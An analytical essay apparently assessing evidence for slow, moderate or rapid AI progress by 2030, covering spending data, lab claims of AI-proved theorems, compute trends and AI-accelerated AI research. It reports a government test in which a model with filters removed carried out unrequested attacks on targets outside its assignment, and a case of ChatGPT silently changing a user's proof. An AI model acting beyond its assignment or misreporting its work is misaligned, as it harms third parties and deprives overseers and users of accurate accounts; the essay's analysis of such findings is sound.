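About 1% of the firms provide 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic earn from this group. Many are technology companies, financial firms and start-ups with venture capital. A firm that spends $10,200 a month on AI per employee could hire a well-paid worker for each employee with the same money. Some of these firms presumably resell AI inside their own products, but others must be using it to do a great deal of work. The median firm spends $16 a month per employee, which would buy little more than a cheap subscription for each.

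Falling prices make revenue a less reliable measure of growth. Spending in Ramp's data rose by only 1.65% in October, but the average price of processing a million tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) fell by 21%. If all spending were on tokens, the number processed would have risen by about 29% in a month. Flat revenue would therefore be poor evidence that use or capability had stalled.

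### More code, but not as many products

Software developers have adopted AI more thoroughly than almost any other group. Engineering accounts for 72% of the AI spending whose purpose Ramp can identify. If heavy use reliably produced finished work, the increase in output should appear first in software.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose research MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding increase in downloads. At the highest estimate, each release involved about twice as much coding activity as before.

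This gap has several possible explanations. Developers may be writing more code that nobody needs, or AI may be splitting the same work into more pieces. Coding is also only part of making a product. If AI made coding 2.8 times as fast but left planning, review and testing unchanged, a team that had spent about 36% of its time on coding would finish 30% more releases. The gap is therefore compatible with AI being very good at coding but of little help with everything else.

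This result matters less for the scenarios' software clauses than it may seem. A freelance job often begins after someone else has decided what to build, so AI could do almost all such jobs while releases rise only modestly. The gap matters more to anyone who treats the volume of AI-written code as a measure of finished work. The lack of growth in downloads has another explanation, which is that users have limited time for new software, however good it is.

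### Customer service

Firms are trying to automate customer service. In Ramp's data, customer support rose from 0.8% of AI spending in June 2026 to 13.3% in October. Firms often choose relatively cheap models for this work, so the scenarios' cost condition is unlikely to be the obstacle.

Some firms automated too early. The Swedish payments company Klarna announced in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In 2025 it began recruiting people again, after its chief executive conceded that cutting costs had harmed quality. Even wide unsupervised use can therefore be misleading evidence of what AI can do for a while, because the firm saves on wages at once, while customers bear the mistakes until they complain or leave. The case concerns the systems of 2024 and 2025, so it has little bearing on what the best models of late 2026 could do.

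In the slow scenario AI resolves most complaints, and in the moderate one it replaces nearly all of a team. These outcomes are further apart than they sound, because AI tends to leave the hard cases for people. If AI resolves 80% of complaints and each of the others takes three times as long to handle as one of those, the remaining 20% make up 43% of the original work. Resolution rates can also count customers who gave up as resolved. A better record would follow the same complaints for some weeks and report how many customers had to contact the firm again.

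### The dispute over young workers

If AI were replacing people, employers might first stop hiring beginners, whose simpler tasks are easier to automate. According to Karger and colleagues, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in 2025 that after generative AI spread, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell by 13% relative to other workers. In their revision of August 2026, the gap was 19%. Such a gap can grow without any job losses in the exposed group if the comparison group gains jobs. But employment also fell in absolute terms, by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026 in the two most exposed fifths of occupations, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026).

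Researchers disagree about the cause of this pattern, though few dispute the pattern itself. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) summarises work on both sides. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted AI compared with firms that didn't, while senior employment hardly changed. Exposed tasks were also disappearing from advertisements for junior jobs. Humlum and Vestergaard found the same pattern by age in Denmark, but it was unrelated to whether a firm encouraged the use of AI. Lambert and Schindler could explain the fall in junior hiring by how suitable the jobs were for remote work. The Budget Lab at Yale found little relationship between exposure to AI and total employment.

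The Danish result is a serious but not decisive problem for the AI explanation. An effect of AI should be larger where firms use more of it, but encouraging employees to use a chatbot is a much smaller step than redesigning jobs around AI. The rise in wages in the exposed jobs is also hard to interpret. Murphy and colleagues think it could point to a shortage of workers, while Karger and colleagues find it consistent with firms employing fewer but more experienced people.

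The timing also makes it unlikely that early job losses reflect AI doing a beginner's whole job. The comparison begins in late 2022, and the best model of March 2023 had a 50% time horizon of 3.5 minutes. Some employers may have cut hiring because they expected AI to do the whole job, and AI actually doing it is a more plausible explanation for losses in 2026. Even if AI caused the whole decline, the same pattern could come from experienced workers using a capable assistant, which the slow scenario already includes.

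### Robotaxis

Ride-hailing is a case where AI does the entire job and a passenger bears the risk, so each trip without a driver is strong evidence of capability on that route. LEAP's baseline was 36,000 robotaxi trips a day out of 13.6 million US ride-hailing trips, a little over a quarter of one per cent. The median expert expected 20% by 2030. That requires 6.2 doublings, or one about every ten and a half months from mid-2025. With the total number of trips held constant, the path looks like this:

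| | Robotaxi trips a week | Share of US ride-hailing |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP's baseline | 250,000 | 0.26% |
| Waymo's own figure, February 2026 | over 400,000 | over 0.42% |
| Needed by the end of 2026 to be on the path | 820,000 | 0.9% |
| Median forecast for 2030 | 19 million | 20% |

Waymo, a sister company of Google, was close to the path in early 2026. A company can keep up such growth for a while by adding cars and cities, but the later doublings are much larger, and the last requires more than nine million additional trips a week.

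The trips are weaker evidence on the moderate scenario's driving clause, which requires level 5. Waymo's cars operate at level 4, which means they drive without anyone ready to take over but, unlike a level-5 car, only within limits the company sets, such as particular areas, roads and weather. Because people order most rides in cities, level-4 services might reach 20% of all trips without ever driving on a snowy mountain road. Better evidence on level 5 is how quickly a service can open in an unfamiliar place and how often its cars need advice from remote staff.

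Scale does matter for the rapid clause, in which robotaxis are 99.9% safer than human drivers. If human drivers have one crash of a certain kind every million miles, a fleet that is 99.9% safer has one every billion miles. Demonstrating this with 95% confidence would take about three billion miles without such a crash. The fleet would need 29 years to cover that distance at 400,000 five-mile trips a week, or about seven months at 19 million. A panel in 2030 could therefore hardly confirm this clause from road data unless robotaxis had already become common.

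### Robots in factories and homes

Factories have used robots for decades to weld and paint car bodies. These robots repeat a programmed movement in a prepared place, which is roughly what the slow scenario's clause on factory robots describes. Sales figures don't measure the adaptability that the moderate clause requires, because a robot that does one task counts the same as one that can do fifty. The useful measure is how many hours an engineer needs to move a robot from one task to another.

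Robot vacuum cleaners are common in homes, but they can't pick up a cup or open a dishwasher, so they have no bearing on the household clauses. More general robots can have human help that the buyer doesn't see. When 1X opened orders for its home robot Neo in October 2025, it planned for remote staff to guide the robot through chores it had not learned. The slow scenario allows occasional help but the moderate one allows none, so a sales record would support the moderate clause only if it also gave the hours of remote assistance per chore.

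## Reports from laboratories, evaluators and the press

Deployment records accumulate slowly and cover only released products. A report that an AI system has done something new can appear within hours, and for unreleased systems it is often the only evidence. The scenarios' clauses about research depend heavily on such reports, because nobody counts discoveries the way a ride-hailing company counts trips.

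### How far a report should move a forecast

A laboratory that announces a breakthrough has usually built the system, chosen the test, graded the results and decided which of them to publish. Each of those choices can make the system look better than it is, even if nobody lies. Publishing the method helps, especially if the laboratory also reports failures, since solving ten problems out of twelve shows more ability than solving ten out of a thousand. Giving outsiders access to the system helps more, and a successful replication by another group is better still, because that group is unlikely to make the same mistakes.

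A source's incentives also matter, though they are rarely a reason to dismiss a claim. Laboratories want customers and investors, news outlets want readers, and evaluators want laboratories to keep giving them access. A forecaster can allow for these incentives by asking how often such a report would appear if the claim were false.

Take the earlier example of an AI system that completes nine in ten freelance software jobs of up to five days, with the same probabilities as before: 80% on the way to the rapid scenario, 40% for moderate and 10% for slow. This time the forecaster also has to decide how far to trust the report. She expects a laboratory to announce the feat with a probability of 80% if its system can do it and 30% if it can't, perhaps because the laboratory tested only tidy jobs. Independent testers would confirm a real success just as often, but a system that falls short would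 fool them only 4% of the time. With these invented numbers, the same claim has quite different effects:

| Scenario | Starting probability | After the laboratory's announcement | After an independent test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 30% | 21% | 10% |
| Moderate | 50% | 51% | 51% |
| Rapid | 20% | 28% | 39% |

Her probability that the system exists starts at 39%. The independent test raises it to 93%, while the announcement raises it to only 63%, entirely because the test has a lower rate of false alarms.

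### Laboratories' figures for automated research

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise that work. Anthropic acknowledged using its own models to make the ratings.

A model that rates Claude's work too generously would inflate the 26%. That alone would not explain the increase since February, unless Anthropic also changed the rating model or the kind of work it rated. Claude's share can also rise without people doing any less. If people carried out 100 projects and Claude led 35 small additional ones that nobody would otherwise have done, an index that counted projects equally would put Claude's share at 26%. Outside researchers could test the index by rating a random sample of the same work without seeing the models'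 ratings.

OpenAI made a similar claim on 6 September in *Research acceleration* (2026), announcing that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks which would take a skilled researcher a few days. People direct the work and set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that over half of the 4-to-8-hour tasks that agents completed successfully still needed human intervention. OpenAI's intern assists human researchers, whereas the moderate scenario describes autonomous laboratories with human assistants.

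Kirgis and colleagues (2026) provide an outside check in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. They gave agents running on Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished projects for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both of the resulting papers. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had a similar outcome.

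The agents couldn't have memorised unpublished answers, and the judges knew the subject better than anyone. But authors may judge harshly when someone else answers their question differently, and there were only two cases. Even a system that produced acceptable papers half the time would fail both one time in four. The result is decent evidence that in mid-2026 engineering skill was ahead of research judgement, and METR's November tests support this. It is weak evidence about how often the best systems of December 2026 would fail, because the sample was so small and developers have since released stronger models. It also doesn't show whether automated research speeds up AI progress itself.

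### Who made the discovery?

Credit for the enzyme system that Anthropic announced on 23 September is disputed. Reuters reported the company's statement that Claude had helped discover the system. A group in Copenhagen then told *The New York Times* that it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude.

The enzyme system can be real and important even if Claude contributed little to finding it. The slow scenario already allows for a model that summarises what a researcher has typed in, whereas finding a new mechanism from public data would be evidence for the higher scenarios. The best test would be to repeat the work without the Copenhagen group's findings and see whether Claude still reached the same conclusion. Failing that, outsiders would need the complete record of what people told the model and when.

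### What a computer-checked proof establishes

Such claims are easier to check in mathematics, because a computer can verify a proof. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal system had settled the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for the motion of fluids always have smooth solutions. The reported result is that smooth solutions can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a written proof and a version in Lean, a programming language whose software checks every logical step.

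The question is one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for solving each. Some headlines were unqualified, such as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). Three days later, the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) called the problem "apparently" settled. Mathematicians interviewed for NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the 166-page proof was technically correct but had so far learned very little from it.

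Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* explains that even with a Lean check, someone must still confirm that the statement at the top of the file is the real problem. Someone must also compare the code with the written paper, because a valid Lean proof may follow a different argument.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give a simple example of ChatGPT changing a proof while translating it. A user gave ChatGPT a faulty proof of the true claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and the user asked for that argument in Lean, a proof-checking language. ChatGPT used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change, and Lean accepted the result even though the user's own proof was still wrong.

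Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's work. In one lemma, the paper controls a function's derivatives with four additional derivatives of the input, while the Lean version needs five and so proves something weaker. Elsewhere, the two versions differ in both the estimate and the argument for it. They do not claim the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI thinks its models may have found two distinct proofs.

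The mismatch matters little for judging capability, because if the Lean statement correctly expresses the theorem, the system proved it, whichever argument it used. It matters more for the usefulness of AI research, since other mathematicians would build on lemmas in the paper that no computer has checked.

Lean also can't show where the ideas came from. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had worked on closely related problems for nearly a year, partly with OpenAI's coding tool. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication. The company could not rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. That possibility doesn't affect whether the theorem is true,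 but it makes the case somewhat weaker evidence that AI can originate solutions.

The price also makes it doubtful that the system met the scenarios' cost condition. OpenAI ran as many as 10,000 agents at once for about 88 hours, at a cost of millions of dollars. If the condition allows only a mathematician's pay for 88 hours, the system far exceeded it. If it allows pay for however long a mathematician would have needed, two million dollars would cover ten years at a salary of 200,000 dollars, and nobody knows whether ten years would have been enough.

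### 722 manuscripts and what followed

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* adds that OpenAI had posed roughly 4,000 problems, and that the average result used as much computing as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. The average result therefore used far less computing than the Navier–Stokes proof.

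Laboratories often leave out the number of attempts, which is valuable information. If each group answers one problem, OpenAI published answers to about 9% of the problems it tried. The true success rate could be higher, because the company left out results it judged less significant, or lower, because some published proofs may be wrong. OpenAI did not publish its prompts, so outsiders can't tell how much guidance the model received. They also can't repeat the test without access to the model.

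OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and affected two related ones, and that OpenAI revised 14 others. The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts make up 2.4% of the total, but this is not an error rate, because specialists had hardly begun to read the manuscripts. Checking a random sample of those without a Lean version would give a better estimate. If specialists checked 60 and found no errors, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of the manuscripts without a Lean version were faulty.

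OpenAI and Anthropic's Alpöge made further claims in the following weeks. By early December the evidence for the main ones stood as follows:

| Claim | What is public | Checks by outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes, for a fluid under an external force (OpenAI, September) | Paper and Lean code | Mathematicians believe it correct; paper and code differ |
| 372 groups of results (OpenAI, October) | Manuscripts, many with Lean code; no prompts | Incomplete; three manuscripts withdrawn |
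| Yang–Mills theory, existence only (OpenAI, October) | Lean code; written proof withheld as of November | Five physicists accept it |
| Riemann hypothesis (Alpöge with Claude, November) | Lean code and a short note | Lean specialists certified statement and proof |
| Navier–Stokes without an external force (Buckmaster and Alpöge with AI, November) | Paper and code; a numerical certificate was missing at release | None reported in late November |

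The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, has the strongest verification. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Leaves Clay Institute Weighing* (2026) reports that two organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof a day after its release. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem correctly stated the hypothesis, and separate programs checked the proof, which has about 17 million lines. Anthropic had much to gain from the news because it floated on the stock market that week, but its motives can't affect whether those programs accept the proof.

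Press accounts conflicted even on whether the statement had been checked. An explainer in Hindustan Times said that nobody outside the team had reported checking it, while the same newspaper's *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reported the certification. In such cases, the checkers' own account should settle the matter.

The Riemann proof is stronger evidence of Claude's ability than of its autonomy. Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem. Claude then "far outpaced" him and supplied key steps. He acknowledges he is not an expert in the parts Claude worked out.

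In the slow scenario, AI rarely produces new and workable solutions to difficult problems. That description is now hard to defend for mathematics, because even if half of OpenAI's 372 groups turned out to be wrong, 186 would remain. A sceptic could still argue that 9% of attempts counts as "rarely".

One clause of the rapid scenario describes autonomous researchers that shorten years of work to months, weeks or days. An 88-hour solution to a problem that had been open for about 90 years resembles that description, but the clause's examples are energy-storage materials and bespoke cancer cures, which need experiments. No program can verify a cure the way Lean verifies a proof. Success in mathematics is therefore strong evidence against the slow clause within mathematics, but only modest evidence for the rapid clause as a whole.

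### How LEAP defines a credible report

Question-writers have to decide in advance which sources they will accept. For LEAP's question on the best FrontierMath score, Murphy and colleagues name Epoch AI as the source, and staff at the Forecasting Research Institute confirm the figure. If there is no credible report from Epoch AI, or if nobody has published a score in the preceding year (for instance because the benchmark is saturated), the institute decides with input from at least three experts in AI evaluation who are not on the panel. It may also adjust or disqualify a score if the model saw the problems during training.

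Under another provision, if Epoch AI changes the problems other than by adding Tier 4, the institute must commission a test on the original version of April 2025, or turn to the experts if that is impossible. Epoch AI's corrections of June 2026 appear to trigger this rule. Using the original version keeps the question the same for everybody, but it also preserves the mistakes. If more than a quarter of the original answers were wrong, a model that solved every problem correctly would score below 75%, the median expert's forecast for 2030.

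LEAP also asks whether AI will solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027, 2030 or 2040. A "yes" requires credible reports from the Clay Mathematics Institute that AI found a solution, or that people found one and testify to substantial AI assistance. Assistance counts as substantial only if most of a panel of five specialists agree that the AI's contribution is original and important, and "likely could not have been produced without the AI".

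The panel's test depends on what would have happened otherwise, so experts could agree on every fact and still vote differently. For example, OpenAI's proof about Yang–Mills theory, which describes three of the four fundamental forces, builds on methods that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. In Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the physicist Edward Witten guesses that ten people like Balaban would have finished the work by the 1990s. An expert who agrees with Witten could consider the AI's work important but not necessary.

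Timing is a bigger risk for the 2027 question. According to Infobae's *Instituto Clay valorará si la solución al problema de Navier-Stokes depende* (2026), a prize requires publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians, so no prize for the 2026 claims can come before September 2028. LEAP's rule requires a report, not a prize, and the institute will have to decide what wording is enough. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026) comes close to meeting this rule. It calls the announcement that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis "had been found and formally verified" a moment of enormous historic significance, but it awards no prize and stresses the human understanding still to come.

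Other questions use stricter rules. Metaculus' *when will ai solve a millennium problem* (2024) requires that the AI system work independently and that the proof appear in a peer-reviewed mathematics journal. The Riemann proof would probably not qualify, even if a journal published it, because Alpöge chose the approach. LEAP's question could count the same proof, so two forecasters who both predicted it correctly could be scored right on one question and wrong on the other.

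### System cards, government tests and withheld evidence

Laboratories release many new models with a system card, which describes how they tested the model and what they found. It usually includes more of the method and more of the unwelcome results than a launch announcement. In its June 2026 card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic conceded that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It also concluded that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

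An admission like this deserves some extra trust, but less than an admission of failure would, because a warning that a model is dangerously capable also advertises its capability. A system card is still a self-report, though an unusually detailed one, because the company chooses the tests and interprets the results.

The UK's AI Security Institute does not sell models, and it can test systems under conditions unavailable to the public. In September 2026, The Next Web described the institute's pre-release tests of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cybersecurity filters switched off. Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Outsiders testing the public version, which refuses advanced hacking requests, could not have measured this. These results provide little evidence about the research clauses, but they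 show that tests of released products can miss what the underlying model can do.

Evaluators with this kind of access often see more than they can publish. For instance, METR's November assessment of Anthropic drew partly on unreleased models. METR's judgement is better evidence than the company's alone, but readers need to know who decided what to withhold, whether METR saw all the evidence, and whether it was free to publish a disagreement. If a laboratory can veto unfavourable findings, their absence is very weak evidence.

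The amount of text withheld is a poor guide to how well readers can check or interpret a result. OpenAI withheld a 1,147-page written Yang–Mills proof, but outsiders can still check the theorem because the committee of physicists published about a million lines of Lean code. Omitting a single number from a report on automated research, such as how many projects the system failed, could make the main result impossible to interpret.

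## Whether the present pace will last to 2030

Even a fully verified report shows only what AI can do at the time. Benchmarks and time horizons also show how fast it has been improving. Classifying progress by 2030 as slow, moderate or rapid also requires an assumption about the four years until then. A forecaster who extends the trend since 2024 assumes that it will continue.

### Government scenarios for 2030

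The OECD, whose members are mostly wealthy countries, has written four scenarios for AI in 2030 and considers all of them plausible. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) present them in the *International AI Safety Report*, which appeared in February. The last column adds the closest match among the Forecasting Research Institute's scenarios:

| OECD scenario | AI in 2030 | How it comes about | Closest match |
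|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Does tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with a lot of human support | Larger training runs stop paying off, investment drops, or no major algorithmic breakthrough arrives | Slow, or short of it |
| Progress slows | Useful assistant; physical tasks only in controlled places such as factories | Existing methods still bring gains, but reasoning skills transfer less well than hoped and investors see lower returns | Slow |
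| Progress continues | Expert collaborator that does month-long professional tasks on a computer | Compute and data keep growing, and developers overcome weaknesses such as learning on the job | Moderate |
| Progress accelerates | Matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks | Algorithmic breakthroughs, and growing help from AI in developing AI | Rapid, for digital work |

The last two rows match least closely. A month-long task is much longer than the five days in the moderate software clause. In the OECD's fastest scenario, AI still lags behind people at most physical tasks, so a world that matched that scenario exactly would not meet the rapid clauses on plumbing and household chores.

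The OECD's pathways all begin "after 2025", so the slowest one can already be compared with what has happened since. The best ECI score rose from 155 in December 2025 to 167 in September 2026. Progress could still stall, but at a higher level than the OECD describes.

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes three trajectories. In the first, AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks. In the second, it matches most people at most cognitive tasks, and in the third, it outperforms experts at virtually all of them. These correspond roughly to slow, moderate and rapid progress, though they again leave out robots. The office divides each of the first two trajectories into two scenarios that differ in things other than capability, such as adoption, job losses and security.

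The Government Office for Science did not estimate how likely each scenario is, and Bengio and colleagues find little agreement among experts. To choose between the scenarios, a forecaster has to look at what drives progress.

### Compute, money and electricity

Developers have increased the compute (the amount of calculation that chips perform) in the largest training runs about fivefold a year. Five more years at that rate would multiply it by about 3,000. Bengio and colleagues cite forecasts that it could grow 125-fold by 2030 without hitting hard limits, which is only about 2.6-fold a year over the same five years.

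The world's stock of AI chips is growing more slowly than the largest training runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the stock multiplies by about 3.3 each year. If both trends continue, the largest run's share of all chips has to rise by half every year. In 2024 OpenAI used only about 10% of its research compute for final training runs, and a share that grows by half each year takes between five and six years to get from 10% to 100%. But the other 90% went to experiments, so raising the share for final runs would leave a smaller share for the work that produces better algorithms.

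How much would slower growth in compute matter? Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate from Epoch AI's data that amounts to about 15 ECI points for every tenfold increase in training compute. They assume that a tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency, meaning that developers need a tenth of the compute for the same result, has the same effect. With efficiency tripling every year, their central figure, the arithmetic gives:

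| Yearly growth in training compute | ECI points a year | Best ECI at the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times (recent trend) | 18 | 243 |
| 3.3 times (same as the stock of chips) | 15 | 232 |
| 2.6 times (the 125-fold forecast) | 13 | 225 |
| None | 7 | 198 |

The first row is slightly above the 14 to 16 points a year that Epoch AI has observed, so the formula is roughly right for the recent past. Compute accounts for more than half of the gain in that row, but if its growth fell from 5 times to 2.6 times a year, the pace would drop by only about a quarter. A moderate hardware slowdown is therefore weak evidence for the slow scenario. The last row is probably too optimistic, because efficiency would be unlikely to keep tripling if laboratories also had no additional compute for experiments.

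Funding is the least stable of the physical drivers. Bengio and colleagues put the compute cost of the largest training runs at the time at about 500 million dollars, and expected the next generation to cost between 1 and 10 billion. According to the Government Office for Science, capital spending by the largest technology firms more than doubled between 2023 and 2025. Laboratories pay for much of this with money from investors rather than customers, so their budgets depend on expectations, which can change in a few months. OpenAI has already discontinued one model, GPT-4.5, even though it improved about as much as its extra compute implied.

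Electricity and chips change more slowly. Bengio and colleagues expect the largest training runs of 2030 to need 4 to 16 gigawatts, while OpenAI's planned Stargate data centre would reach 1.2 gigawatts. Bengio and colleagues think that American power projects and links between data centres in different regions can probably support runs of about 10 gigawatts, which covers the middle of that range but not the top. Local opposition is a newer obstacle. Cunningham and colleagues note that it led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

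A chip factory takes three to five years to build, so one started in 2027 will open between 2030 and 2032. Chip supply in 2030 therefore depends mostly on factories that already exist or are under construction. Hardware could fall short of expectations before 2030, but it is unlikely to exceed them by much.

### Why estimates of algorithmic efficiency differ so much

Anson Ho and others estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given result in pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, falls by a factor of 3 every year, though they could not rule out any factor from 2 to 6. Other estimates collected by Cunningham and colleagues range from 1.5 to 10.

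The lowest figure, from Gundlach and others, is for small models. For the largest models, they found a factor of 2.5 a year. The highest figure, from Ho in 2026, covers everything developers do to a model, including the later training that teaches it to reason. But Whitfill and others also studied the whole process and found a factor of only 3.5 a year.

Part of the spread in efficiency estimates comes from the method. Researchers can't observe algorithmic efficiency directly, so they take the growth in capability, subtract what the growth in compute explains, and attribute the rest to algorithms. Estimates of training compute have been uncertain for models released since 2024, and any error in them carries over into the efficiency estimate. If a model used twice as much compute as outsiders assume, they will overestimate its efficiency gain by a factor of two.

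The ECI provides a rough check on estimates of efficiency growth. If efficiency had grown 10 times a year while training compute grew 4 to 5 times, the index should have risen by about 25 points a year on the slope used above, but it rose by 14 to 16. Either the estimate of 10 is too high, or compute has grown much less than people think, or the gains were in skills that the ECI's benchmarks don't test. Efficiency growth of about 3 times a year fits the index best.

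Whether the efficiency gain would persist without more hardware also matters more than its size. Gundlach and others found that many improvements help mainly at large scale. In the extreme case, better algorithms would bring no benefit until someone had built the data centre to run them in.

### AI that speeds up AI research

All of this assumes that people improve algorithms at a steady rate. AI now does part of that work, and better AI may do more of it. This feedback is the main reason to expect progress much faster than the trend.

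Fully automating AI research would not guarantee an intelligence explosion. The mathematician I. J. Good thought in 1965 that it would, because an ultraintelligent machine could design a better one. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the difficulty of finding new ideas may grow faster than the machines improve. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if progress keeps speeding up without any increase in researchers, chips or other outside inputs.

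Their condition for this has three links:

1. One more ECI point increases the effective amount of research by some percentage. This is the least known of the three.
2. More research raises algorithmic efficiency. Both have grown about threefold a year, so 1% more research eventually brings about 1% more efficiency.
3. Each 1% of efficiency adds about 0.065 ECI points.

The loop sustains itself if one extra ECI point eventually leads to at least one more. With these values, that happens when each point makes research at least 15% more productive.

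To see how close AI is, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which made little measurable difference to engineers' productivity, with Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points more. Staff at Anthropic estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is 9% a point. The economists think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and the best guess in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* is only about 1.55 times, with low confidence. Using the same 16 points for different guesses gives:

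| Gain in research productivity over 16 ECI points | Gain per point | Further points that one point leads to |
|---|---|---|
| 1.55 times (Redwood Research) | 2.8% | 0.18 |
| 2 times (top of a METR survey of technical workers) | 4.4% | 0.28 |
| 4 times (Anthropic's staff) | 9% | 0.56 |
| About 10 times | 15% | About 1 |

Even the generous estimate is well below the threshold of 1, but a loop below 1 still has large effects. At 0.5, each gain from more chips or more researchers leads to a further gain half as large, then one a quarter as large, and so on, so the total eventually reaches double the original gain. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also distinguishes speed from self-amplification, since very fast progress can occur without self-amplification, which can itself begin before anyone sees an acceleration.

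The calculation is sensitive to two assumptions. One is that the fourfold gain was spread evenly over the 16 points. If it all came during the last eight, the recent rate would be 19% a point and the loop would already sustain itself. The other is the rate of efficiency growth in the second link. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, which is Ho's highest estimate, the threshold falls from 15% to about 7%, below the average rate of 9%. However, OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is growing that much faster than in the past, each unit of it is producing less progress, and the threshold is higher than 15%.

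In a note METR (2026) published in July, two of the economists called the calibration very loose and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Their caution seems right. The estimates suggest that the feedback loop is still too weak to sustain such an acceleration, but it would not be very surprising if they were off by a factor of two.

### Whether the loop will get stronger

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* scenario describes how the present pace could last to 2030. As Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* summarises it, AI becomes good enough at coding to automate its own research. Within months it generates the data and practice environments to train its successors, and it finds a learning method as efficient as a person's. It can then learn new fields with little human data. On this view, the feedback loop in which AI helps to improve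 AI is weak in 2026 but strengthens with every model.

One objection is that research needs experiments, which need chips. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues in response that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed number of chips can run more experiments each year. This argument depends on small experiments being informative about large models, and it is much weaker if the improvements that matter appear only at full scale, as Gundlach's results suggest.

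Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who expects AI to improve at AI research as it did at mathematics, where it went from failing at four-digit addition to research-level proofs in about three years. He argues that collecting the many easy gains people have missed takes persistence and huge capacity. The comparison works well for tasks such as making code run faster, where a computer can measure the result at once, but less well for choosing a new model design, which may take weeks of computing to test.

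Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Redwood Research's guess of 1.55 times gives almost the same answer in the table above, since 0.18 has to grow by a factor of about 5.6 to reach 1. Naam also argues that AI automates only short pieces of the research process, and that each step of progress will need far more compute and money than the last. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas similarly conclude from research spending that progress has become faster but each unit of it now costs more.

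Naam's remaining argument, that no acceleration is visible yet, is weaker now that METR's November assessment of Anthropic has found that the pace of progress there roughly doubled. Noahpinion reports that METR confidently excluded faster growth in training compute as the cause and guessed that AI itself was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Woodhouse, in *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming*, takes Anthropic's acknowledgement of a possible doubling to mean that the company has largely met its own definition of recursive self-improvement. But a loop of about 0.5 is enough to double the pace in the long run, so the finding is compatible with a loop that never sustains itself. It does make the lowest estimates in the table harder to believe, though it supports little more than that, because the data are private, the index is Anthropic's, and the 80% is a guess.

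An acceleration could also be narrow or short. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of two processes that each use half of a system's compute. If AI reduces the compute needed for one of them to almost nothing, total efficiency only doubles, and further gains depend on improving the other. They think a lasting acceleration is more likely to come first in tasks that a computer can check, such as software and mathematics, than in the wider range of skills needed across the economy.

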